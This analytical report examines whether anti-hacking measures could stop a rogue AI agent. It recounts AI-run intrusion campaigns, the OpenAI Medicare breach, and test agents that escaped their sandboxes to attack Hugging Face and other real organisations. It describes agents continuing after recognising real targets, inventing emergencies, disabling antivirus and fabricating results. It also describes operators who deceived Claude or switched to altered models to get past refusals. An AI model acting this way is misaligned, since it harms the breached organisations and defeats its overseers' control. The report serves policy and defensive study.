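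The United States did not formally accuse China of breaking the agreement until December 2018, when it charged two members of APT10. Earlier charges against Boyusec's employees covered activity up to May 2017, but prosecutors did not attribute it to the Chinese government. That allowed Beijing to deny involvement and kept the agreement in place for another year.

The agreement probably restrained some Chinese hackers for a time, but it did not cause the whole decline and did not last. Even this modest result depended on a Chinese president who wanted a successful visit and had the power to have hackers arrested. Nobody could make such a bargain over a rogue AI agent unless the agent itself could make promises that a government had reason to believe.

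### Norms and threats of retaliation

A norm works through reputation, because a government that breaks an agreed rule risks criticism from countries whose goodwill it wants. The G20 group of large economies also adopted the rule against commercial hacking, and twelve American allies condemned China in December 2018.

An American official argued in a Washington speech that the rule was already a real international norm. He said that 90 per cent of the economic espionage cases charged over eight years involved China, and inferred that other countries were not doing it (FCW, *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle*, 2019). But the figure covers only cases that American prosecutors chose to charge, so it may partly reflect where they looked. John Carlin, who had helped begin the policy of charging state hackers, told the same audience that criminal action alone was never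 the strategy.

Shaming a government can also provoke more hacking. Russia cared enough about investigations into its athletes' doping and the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Britain, to hack the organisations involved. Hinck and Maurer think it wanted to discredit them.

Threats of retaliation have a similar problem. The threat of sanctions seems to have worked on China in 2015. But Iranian hackers flooded American banks' websites with traffic from 2011 to 2013, which analysts saw as revenge for sanctions and Stuxnet. The risk of such retaliation is one reason governments hold back. In 2018 the Justice Department reportedly wanted to sanction several Chinese firms over APT10's thefts, but the Treasury thought this would escalate the trade war.

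Rogue AI agents seem even harder to threaten. A threat works only if the target can escape punishment by obeying. An agent may well want to keep running, but the authorities would want to shut it down however it behaved. They could promise to store its weights safely if it surrendered, but the agent would have to trust that promise, and the authorities would have to believe that it had surrendered every copy.

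### Persistent engagement

Since 2018, US Cyber Command, the military's hacking organisation, has followed a strategy called persistent engagement. Its operators continually work against hostile groups, often in foreign networks, instead of threatening punishment and waiting to be attacked. They disrupt servers, expose malware and warn possible victims. A group that has to keep repairing its own systems should have less time for attacks.

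During the American elections of November 2018, Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran political influence campaigns on social media. That could keep the company quiet during the vote but could not make Russia give up interfering in elections.

The bank that commissioned the Columbia SIPA study also wanted to know whether disclosures could support this strategy. The students concluded that disclosures help somewhat, because they set adversaries back and lead potential victims to improve their defences. But the setbacks are too small to change most adversaries' decisions, and having to rebuild can make a group more resilient and creative. The students recommended choosing disclosures carefully and combining them with other kinds of pressure.

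Other critics worry about escalation. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, has warned that adversaries may see constant pressure as aggression and respond more aggressively, worsening the conflict that the strategy's supporters expect it to calm. The students' cases can't resolve this because the students measured how long groups paused, not how angry their governments became.

Much of persistent engagement could be used against an AI agent, because cutting a connection works however the attacker feels about it. The agent wouldn't get tired or discouraged, as people might, but it would lose machines and money. It has no army to retaliate with, but its servers could be in a country that has one, and officials there might not believe that foreign military hackers had come only for the agent.

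### Which measures could reach an AI agent?

| Lever | What it presupposes | Record against groups | Could it touch a rogue AI agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indictment | Fear of prison or exposure, or a government that dislikes embarrassment | Few arrests; two Chinese groups seemed to vanish, but most groups continued | Only its human helpers, though published evidence would help defenders |
| Arrest abroad | A body, and a wish to travel | Stops individuals, mostly outsiders working for a state | Only its human helpers |
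| Sanctions on individuals | Property abroad, or a need for foreign business | Rarely stop a group | Could block its wallets and frighten its suppliers |
| Rewards for information | Somebody who knows a secret and will sell it | Hard to judge because informants stay secret | Through people who work for it or house its machines |
| Diplomatic bargain | A government that can give orders and wants something in return | Some restraint by China after 2015, which did not last | No, but governments could agree to help one another stop it |
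| Agreed norms | Concern for reputation | Help allies to condemn an attack together; often broken | No, but they could bind governments and developers |
| Threat of retaliation | Something to lose, and a way to keep it by obeying | Apparently worked on China in 2015; can provoke revenge | Doubtful |
| Continuous disruption | Machines within reach; to change behaviour, also a commander who counts costs | Delays and extra work | Yes |
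| Closing accounts, seizing servers, repairing flaws | Nothing about the attacker's mind | Groups usually find replacements | Yes, and losing every copy would end it |

The last two kinds of measure act on machines, accounts and flaws. They usually only delay a human group, but they could permanently stop an AI agent if it lost every copy of its weights.

Sanctions and indictments are meant to influence a person, but some of their effects don't require one. They also give banks a reason to block payments and police a legal basis for seizing servers. A government dealing with a rogue agent would want these effects even if nobody expected the agent to appear in court.

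### Is an agent without a government harder to stop?

Some restraints on state-backed hacking groups would not apply to a rogue agent. A government usually has reasons to avoid provoking a war or damaging its own trade, and it can order its hackers to leave a hospital alone. If one of their operations gets out of control, foreign diplomats know which government to contact. Nobody could call off a rogue agent, and it would have no national economy to protect. It might still avoid causing harm that attracts attention, but only while that suited its goals.

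Nobody has to confront a government to stop a rogue agent. With state-backed hackers, American police can't raid their office in Moscow, and officials hesitate over sanctions because the target may be a trading partner with nuclear weapons. But if an agent were running in a Moscow data centre without Russia's permission, Russia would have its own reasons to remove it, since the agent might attack Russian banks next. Countries that protect their own hackers could therefore cooperate against an agent that belonged to none of them.

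Other governments would cooperate only if they believed that the agent was really out of control. A government could blame a runaway AI for its own operation, so a rival might suspect this even when the agent really had escaped. The imitation experiments by Balassone and colleagues suggest that catalogued habits would not settle the question. Evidence from the developer would help more, such as records of the escape or a copy of the weights for comparison. A government might also prefer to capture the agent and use it rather than switch it off.

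### Who answers for the Medicare breach?

An AI agent also has a developer, who can be much easier to reach than a hacker in Moscow. The first large test of this came in Australia, where an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. Somebody had asked the agent, which was running inside OpenAI without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Australia's government has called it a rogue agent, but there is no sign that OpenAI ever lost the ability to switch it off.

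Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The breach took place on 19 June 2026. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, after searching through billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, the company emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

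Agency staff first saw the email the next afternoon. They took until 15 September to confirm the flaw, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. The government was slow, but OpenAI had lost far more time. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, personal information or credentials.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the Medicare breach and described it in a speech to the United Nations (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Within days the company apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, 2026, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*). Its chief strategy officer later apologised to a parliamentary inquiry. North Korea, by contrast,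 responded to American charges against Park Jin Hyok by denying that he existed.

Several Australian experts wanted prosecutors to charge OpenAI over the Medicare attack (Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026)). Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) relays a *Guardian* report that the company will not face criminal penalties. On 10 November a journalist asked Albanese whether this was because OpenAI had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly. Hacking laws generally require somebody to have intended the break-in, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI did.

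The government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the case, though it has not published the review. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) explains that the offence would apply where a company is responsible for developing a model that does harm and has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors could then focus on the company's precautions without having to show that anyone intended the break-in. The punishment in the deterrence formula would fall on the developer, which, unlike the AI agent, has money and managers to lose.

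The government also plans a regulator that could impose significant penalties, for example on companies that refuse independent checks of their models or are slow to report incidents. It intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the people qualified to do these checks will come from.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, thinks fines will not be enough because AI companies are so rich, and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. Hinck and Maurer mention an experiment that supports this concern. When Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late because they treated the fine as a price. Personal liability is harder to treat as a price, but it gives managers a stronger reason to keep quiet.

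Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI reported it, 83 days after it happened. A company that expects prosecution may look less carefully through its old records. To address this, the review also recommends exploring legal protection for developers who report incidents and near misses.

Holding the developer to account also becomes harder once an agent has really escaped. If a thief has copied the weights, the developer may have taken reasonable precautions and still be unable to stop the copy. If the developer is in a country that ignores foreign courts, holding it to account would again involve the difficulty of confronting a government. Australia benefited from dealing with a company that wanted to stay on good terms with it.

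### Emergency-shutdown bills

American legislators have proposed preparing for a shutdown before anyone needs one. Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion article from August, describes three bills in the House of Representatives:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies that develop the most advanced models to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down if a catastrophe threatened.
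- Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. For the most serious incidents, the department would then have 48 hours to notify Congress.
- The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would set national rules for audits, risk management and the reporting of possible catastrophes.

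A shutdown requirement would help while the model was still on machines the company or its cloud provider controlled, but would do little about a copy of the weights on somebody else's chips.

In the Medicare case, if the reporting rule had applied with a seven-day limit from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 19 August, about three weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. But the report would have gone to the Commerce Department in Washington, and somebody there would still have had to tell the Australian government.

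Neither bill would necessarily have shortened the 54 days between the breach and OpenAI's record of it, because a company can't report or shut down something it hasn't noticed.

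## What have intrusion campaigns run largely by AI shown so far?

Nobody told OpenAI's agent to break into the Medicare portal, but in most known intrusions by AI, people deployed the agents for that purpose. These campaigns are the best evidence so far on whether AI agents can respond to defenders as human groups do. The agents often got past obstacles without help, and one group's agents rebuilt its malware whenever security programs recognised it. But no agents in these campaigns visibly rebuilt a whole operation after defenders had shut it down.

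### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found that intruders were using Claude Code, its coding agent, to spy on organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins, whose victims included major technology companies and government agencies.

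Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the operators deceived it by posing as security specialists testing their clients' defences, and gave it small jobs that looked routine. Many copies of Claude worked at once and made several requests a second at the busiest times.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work of searching networks, breaking in and collecting data. Claude also sorted the stolen material by its value to an intelligence service, which APT1 would have needed linguists and industry experts to do. Claude's written records let a campaign resume after a break or pass to another operator. People chose the targets and approved each move from searching to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network, and the final choice of data to take.

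These approvals took little time. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. The operator's share of the working time was roughly 1 to 14 per cent. Automating the approvals would hardly have sped up the campaign, so the operators probably kept them for another reason.

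They may have kept them because they couldn't trust Claude's results. Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The campaign's sustained activity eventually exposed the group. Over ten days Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them, warned the affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. This stopped the group from using those accounts but may not have stopped the spying, because the group seems to have passed its access to some networks to other teams, which could continue without Claude.

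### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Outsiders could check very little of this. AI CERTs, a company that certifies AI skills, says some researchers urged caution because there was little independent validation. Anthropic did not name the victims or explain why it blamed China. It also published none of the server addresses or file traces that other companies could have used to look for the same intruders.

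The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent is hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on the speed, number and pattern of the group's requests, which would not show how long people had spent building the software that directed Claude. The percentage also does not account for how important each piece of work was. Choosing a government ministry as a target may take a minute, but it matters more than an hour of scanning.

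The group relied overwhelmingly on free security-testing tools. Anthropic takes this as a sign that attackers now gain more from combining ordinary tools than from inventing new ones. A sceptic could equally say that a state-backed group used AI to save effort on work it could already do.

Anthropic had an interest in the story, since it sells AI and used its account to recommend AI for defence. But the account also embarrassed the company, because its own product had done the spying and had often got things wrong.

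Later reports make the account more believable in outline, but they don't confirm the percentage or the attribution to China. Other companies have since found people and AI agents dividing the work in much the same way. Anthropic published server addresses and other traces with its next large set of cases, in September 2026. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reports that security experts mostly praised that publication, although it gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse.

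### Lone operators, criminals and spies in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hacking campaigns the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The hackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its stronger models, Fable and Mythos. By then, the methods a suspected state-backed group had used in 2025 had spread to criminals and people working alone.

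One of them was a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks in spring 2026. The activist targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. The stolen data included political parties' donor and member records, and about 140,000 records that revealed people's political opinions. The activist then built a search engine that let anyone look up people connected with the targeted political movement.

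Anthropic says that AI is turning low-level activists like this one into advanced persistent threats. "Advanced" fits the number of break-ins, but "persistent" is harder to justify, because the campaign ran for about a month, whereas APT1 was active for at least seven years.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it, also worked mostly through agents. One of them used agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another case, an affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

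GTG-50020, Anthropic's name for a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously robbed hotel-booking and financial companies, attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The criminal hoped to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but tried more than a dozen routes without success.

The remaining two groups were spies. GTG-10007 was a team of Chinese speakers, at least two of them undergraduates at a university in Hunan, that targeted about 50 organisations. Its AI agents for research and collection kept working while the operators were away. Anthropic does not name a government behind the team, though some of what the agents collected matched the interests of state intelligence. GTG-20006 was Russian and targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic's evidence fits earlier reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard,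 also known as APT29.

Security companies found similar campaigns through their own investigations. In November 2026 Acronis' *BOSSAI* described a single operator in Taiwan who built a system of 12 AI agents and aimed it at hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The targets included emergency services, banks, universities and military systems. The operator's motive was unclear but presumably financial.

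Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has published several cases. Its *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes attackers who used Cairn, a free program for running AI agents. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) counts 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. Human operators started these operations, which got in or retrieved data at ten organisations. On 24 November, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) surveyed further campaigns for Unit 42 in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*.

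The case with the least human involvement comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that a system Google calls "exploit_agent" watched for patches to widely used software. It worked out which flaw each patch fixed, wrote an exploit and used it on sites that had not yet installed the patch. Google's analysts believe this was the first attack in which AI carried out every stage of the intrusion without human involvement.

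| Campaign | Who was behind it | What people did | Targets and confirmed breaches | Errors and traces | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (2025) | State: China, according to Anthropic | Chose targets; approved break-ins, use of passwords and data to take | About 30; "a handful" | False claims about passwords and discoveries; sustained rapid requests | Anthropic closed the accounts |
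| GTG-20006 | State: Russia, probably APT29 | Chose targets; refined the agents' instructions | More than 20; at least eight lost email records | An operator's online alias; server addresses | Anthropic disrupted its use of Claude |
| GTG-10007 | Unknown: Chinese-speaking spies | Developed tools; used the results; carried out some intrusions by hand | About 50; at least three | Detailed notes kept between sessions | Anthropic closed the accounts |
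| GTG-50020 | Criminal | Set the scope for each target; demanded money | About 30 AI companies and others; at least two | Never reached the unreleased model; server addresses | Anthropic disrupted its use of Claude |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Criminal | Set broad goals; handled extortion and sales | No total; one breach exposed about 200 customers | One operator revealed a server address and passwords | Anthropic closed the accounts |
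| French-speaking activist | One person with political aims | Chose targets; directed the building of tools | 42; at least 14 | Server addresses and domains | Anthropic disrupted the use of Claude |
| Cairn operations | Unknown | Started 25 operations | At least 19; ten | Use of a recognisable free program | Unit 42 published its findings |
| BOSSAI | One person, presumably criminal | Built the system; replaced models that refused | Hundreds; universities and emergency services among the breaches | Invented findings; missed targets; system open to inspection | Acronis published its findings |
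| exploit_agent | Unknown: Russian speakers | Built the system; supplied access to AI models | French websites; no total | Noisy activity; Russian comments in the code | Google published its findings |
| Unit 42's survey | Mostly unknown | Gained the first access; set aims; made strategic decisions | More than ten campaigns; no total | Headings and explanatory notes in scripts | Unit 42 published its findings |

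The success rates in the table are hard to compare because a bank is much harder to enter than a small party's website, and because investigators counted targets and breaches differently. The activist got into a third of the targets, the Cairn operators into about half, and GTG-1002 into only a handful out of 30. Acronis warns that people who write about AI attacks pay too little attention to how often the agents fail.

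The table includes only campaigns that somebody detected, so it may overrepresent noisy agents and careless operators. These campaigns may also be a small part of hacking as a whole. Piazza, a Unit 42 specialist, told IT Brew that AI attacks were still rare.

### Speed and traces

Faisal (2026) reports in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* that Unit 42's survey covered more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026. The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds while a person was in control and 1.4 seconds, about 17 times shorter, once an agent took over.

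Whole campaigns did not speed up by that much. In one of them, the intruders issued just over 8,000 commands in 12 days. At 1.4 seconds each, these would take about three hours, so the agent spent most of the 12 days not issuing commands, perhaps waiting for instructions or for slow tasks to finish. In the 2023 formula for the length of an attack, V is an agent's speed relative to a person's. Judging by these figures, V may reach about 17 for issuing commands but be much lower for everything else.

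An intrusion that Unit 42 described in September 2026 gives a better idea of the time saved on a complete job. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that AI agents helped an attacker get through a company's network in less than ten hours. The security company Wallarm says the same work would normally take about two weeks. If that means 80 working hours, the attacker worked at least eight times as fast as usual. Some of the gain came from having several agents search the victim's files at once, rather than from each agent working faster. The attacker used no zero-day and had the agents write an 80-page report on the victim's security weaknesses.

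Criminals can also set up such a campaign quickly. ITPro reports that one criminal used an AI chatbot and a set of written instructions to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords in under six hours.

The agents worked quickly but left conspicuous traces. In every campaign in Unit 42's survey, they organised their commands under headings and added unnecessarily detailed comments. In more than half, their scripts contained notes explaining what they were doing and why. Google also found that automated attackers gave up stealth for speed.

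An operator could easily remove some of these traces, such as by telling the agent to leave out headings and notes. Bianco's pyramid of pain places this sort of change in the middle. Hundreds of commands in quick succession are harder to disguise, because an agent that slows down to look human loses much of its advantage.

The traces also help defenders detect an attack more than they help identify who is behind it. They suggest that an AI agent is at work, but many attackers can use the same agent. Agents often write new code for each victim, so analysts have fewer reused programs to help them recognise a group. Google's analysts knew that the people behind exploit_agent spoke Russian only from the Russian comments in the code, and could not link them to any known group or government.

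### When something blocked an agent

Agents regularly changed their approach during an intrusion without waiting for a person. In one of the campaigns that Dekel and Fakterman surveyed, an agent tried five ways to gain fuller control of a machine. When ready-made programs did not run there, it built its own version on the spot. Another agent, inside the systems of an American hospitality and gaming company, tried to get credentials from a cloud service with an older method, failed, then succeeded with a newer one. CyberInsider reports that Google has also seen attackers use agents that diagnose their own failures.

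WannaCry could do none of this. When the reply to its domain check was not what its author had expected, the worm simply quit.

An agent can also prepare for defenders finding part of its intrusion. One agent in Unit 42's survey used stolen credentials to enter a Windows server and installed web shells, small programs that let an intruder send commands to a server. Within about half an hour it had put them in more than 40 places, using five different versions. A defender who found one would still have had to find the rest. APT29 similarly set up several routes into the networks it cared about.

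In these examples, though, the obstacle seems to have been a setting or an incompatible program that was there before the agent arrived. Getting past it takes persistence and technical knowledge. The campaigns provide little evidence about how an agent would do against defenders who watch it and keep changing the defences, as the State Department's defenders did against APT29 in 2014.

The agents also gave up where a person might have continued. The BOSSAI operator had told them to work independently and not to bother him, and they then ignored a Honduran military base because they considered it outside their assignment. They also produced more data than one person could read, some of it wrong, so the operator had extra work despite delegating so much.

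Errors matter less when an attacker has plenty of targets. After PHP's developers fixed two flaws in the programming language on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google thought most were AI-written, and most did not work. A system like exploit_agent can fail often because it can move on to the next website. GTG-1002, however, was after particular organisations and had to know whether a password worked. This may be why the first attack without people broadly targeted websites, while people still made the main decisions in intrusions deep inside a company's network.

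### When security programs recognised the malware

GTG-20006 came closest to automatic retooling. The Russian group's agents checked whether security products could recognise its malware. If one did, other agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognised it, then made it ready for use. Agents also registered domains and set up servers for the group's deceptive emails. People stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

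In 2014, APT29 needed 26 days to rebuild its malware after Kaspersky's report. If APT29 was also behind this campaign, by 2026 it had handed the same kind of job to AI agents that could start as soon as they found that the malware had been detected. Anthropic did not publish how long a typical rebuild took, so it is unclear how much faster the group had become.

Anthropic concludes that attackers can now, "at least in theory", get round new detections faster than defenders can produce them. This applies best to detections that recognise a particular program. The agents replaced files, servers and domains, which are near the bottom of the pyramid of pain, and removed the traces that security products used to recognise the malware. There is no sign that they replaced the group's methods. Defences that detected the malware's behaviour, or blocked the group's method of getting into email accounts,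 would have been harder for the agents to get round.

The arrangement also had one weakness that APT29 did not have in 2014. The agents that rebuilt the malware ran on Claude, and Anthropic could cut off their access. The rebuilding would then have stopped until somebody connected the agents to another model.

### When an operation lost its model

A whole operation recovers when it resumes work after losing its accounts, servers or secrecy. COLDRIVER, for example, was using new malware five days after Google exposed its old malware. The AI campaigns include only partial equivalents of this kind of recovery, and people were responsible for most of these.

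The BOSSAI operator had to change models because the original ones refused part of the work. Commercial models helped to build the system but refused to look for or exploit weaknesses in other people's computers, and several asked for proof that the work was legal. Chinese models with public weights also refused, and some lectured the operator about the law. The operator, rather than the agents, then arranged a switch to models that somebody had altered to stop them refusing, and ran them on local machines. No provider could block this use by closing an account, but the altered models made more mistakes, and the operator had limited hardware to run them on.

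Some criminals partly automated the replacement of accounts. They stole API keys, which are codes that let a program use a paid service and bill the key's owner. The French-speaking activist's whole campaign ran on several stolen keys, and the software switched among them. When GTG-50020 obtained a victim's keys, the attack switched to them automatically. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one stolen key for about three weeks.

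The formula for servers, S = R × L, also applies to these keys. If a key lasts three weeks and the attackers steal one a week, they will have about three working keys at any time. If an AI company revoked stolen keys after one day, the attackers would have no working key for most of the week unless they stole more.

The agents in these campaigns came closest to obtaining their own compute through stolen keys, which they did much of the work of finding. But people had designed the process, and a person would have had to find another key if the last one had stopped working.

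It is too early to conclude that agents cannot restore a whole operation. Most of these campaigns became public only between September and November 2026, and investigators usually lose track of a group after expelling it. Anthropic can see what attackers do with Claude but cannot follow them to another company's model. GTG-1002 may have resumed its work elsewhere within days. The students at Columbia could study recovery only because they had years of later reports on the same groups.

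### What people still did

In every campaign, a person decided to attack and chose the purpose. People also designed or set up the agents and gave them access to a model, whether they paid for it, stole it or ran it on their own machines.

Most operators kept more of the work for themselves than this. Anthropic found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and worked out how to make money from them. In Unit 42's survey, operators also broke into each network themselves, then told the agent what to look for, such as a payment system. More autonomy did not always mean more damage, since some of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's September report came from operations in which a person directed every step.

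People did the least in the exploit_agent case. Even there, Google's investigators found a settings file with instructions in Russian on where the user should enter the API keys the system needed to reach its AI models.

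## What have AI agents done when nobody told them to break in?

In the campaigns described so far, a person set agents to work on a break-in. In 2026, AI agents also broke into real computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Most were taking security tests for the companies that built them, and went outside the test to look for answers or a target.

A hacking group such as APT29 has four traits that we can look for in these agents. It keeps the same goal from one operation to the next, hides from people who might stop it, has resources that its victims can't switch off, and recovers after being discovered.

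### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve secret text, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in a closed environment and left off the safeguards its public models have.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try something forbidden. From 8 July, some of them reached the internet without permission. They also left messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

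METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

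The agents got in by using login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet and by exploiting flaws they discovered in Hugging Face's systems. On 11 July they ran their own commands on one of the company's servers, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several clusters of its machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

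OpenAI and METR explain the attack slightly differently. OpenAI emphasises that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions, while METR thinks most of them wanted to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to calculate the flags, but after reading a paper about ExploitGym they believed that a scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

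The agents often recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed another's proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered the email manipulative. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

### How the companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, flagged the attack, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later, Hugging Face had worked out that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not which model the system used or who was running it. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

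Hugging Face's investigators wanted AI to help them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial models refused because the records were full of attack commands, so the investigators ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on their own machines. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks down the final count of about 17,600 actions by day. The agents carried out 7,677 of them, more than two-fifths, on 11 July.

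OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI began shutting down the tests and announced its part in the incident the next day.

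It had missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were exchanging messages. The staff decided that the test did not need to stop.

### Claude's mistaken targets

In response to OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three organisations. All six were part of exercises set up with Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

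In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, it eventually identified the system as real but continued.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository where Python programmers get code. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then stole and used. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it talked itself out of believing that the internet was real.

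An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself after it identified the company as unrelated to the exercise.

The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything, although the earliest of these intrusions dated from April. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case in records that its search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, separately reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

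In July, Anthropic considered its three cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had been told to attack and misinformed about where it was. That explanation fits Opus 4.7 poorly, because the model continued after recognising that a system was real. When Anthropic later assessed all four cases, it was most worried about the recklessness of Mythos 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

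### Break-ins during ordinary work

Agents in security tests are told to attack something, so it's unsurprising that some attack the wrong target. But the OpenAI agent in the Medicare breach of June 2026 had only been assigned to research medical spending.

Irregular had seen similar behaviour in experiments it published in March 2026. Its paper *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes a simulated company whose AI agents did office work such as looking up documents, helping with writing and maintaining backups. The agents ran on publicly available models from leading AI companies, and their standing instructions did not mention security.

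In one experiment, a user asked for the name of the next chief executive, which was in a restricted document. One agent reported that it could not open the document. The agent supervising it invented an emergency, claimed that the board was furious and ordered it to exploit any weakness. The first agent then found a flaw in the company's internal website and used it to read the document. In another experiment, an agent disabled a server's antivirus program to complete a download. In a third, agents got company secrets past a system meant to stop leaks.

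The agents behaved this way in only some runs. Irregular thought the backup agent would most often have refused to continue once the antivirus program blocked its download. The experiments therefore show that ordinary work can lead to an attack, but they are a poor guide to how often it would in a real company. The supervising agent also had forceful instructions not to take no for an answer and to have obstacles worked around creatively. Irregular says developers often include such instructions because they make agents more successful. The backup experiment is also a weaker example of unprompted hacking because the user who requested the download was playing an attacker.

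### The cases against the four tests

| Case | Lasting goal | Concealment | Independent resources | Recovery after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Partly: they handed work on, but it served the test | Mostly from automated checks | Other people's servers and accounts, but no compute for the models | Partly: later agents regained access |
| Claude in security tests | No | A disguised package, as part of the exercise | Free accounts; an attempt to get money failed | Not tested |
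| Medicare breach | No sign of one | Not known | None known; the agent ran inside OpenAI | Not tested |
| Irregular's experiments | No | Hid secrets from a leak-prevention system | None | Not tested |

No case met all four tests, and only the Hugging Face attack came close on any of them.

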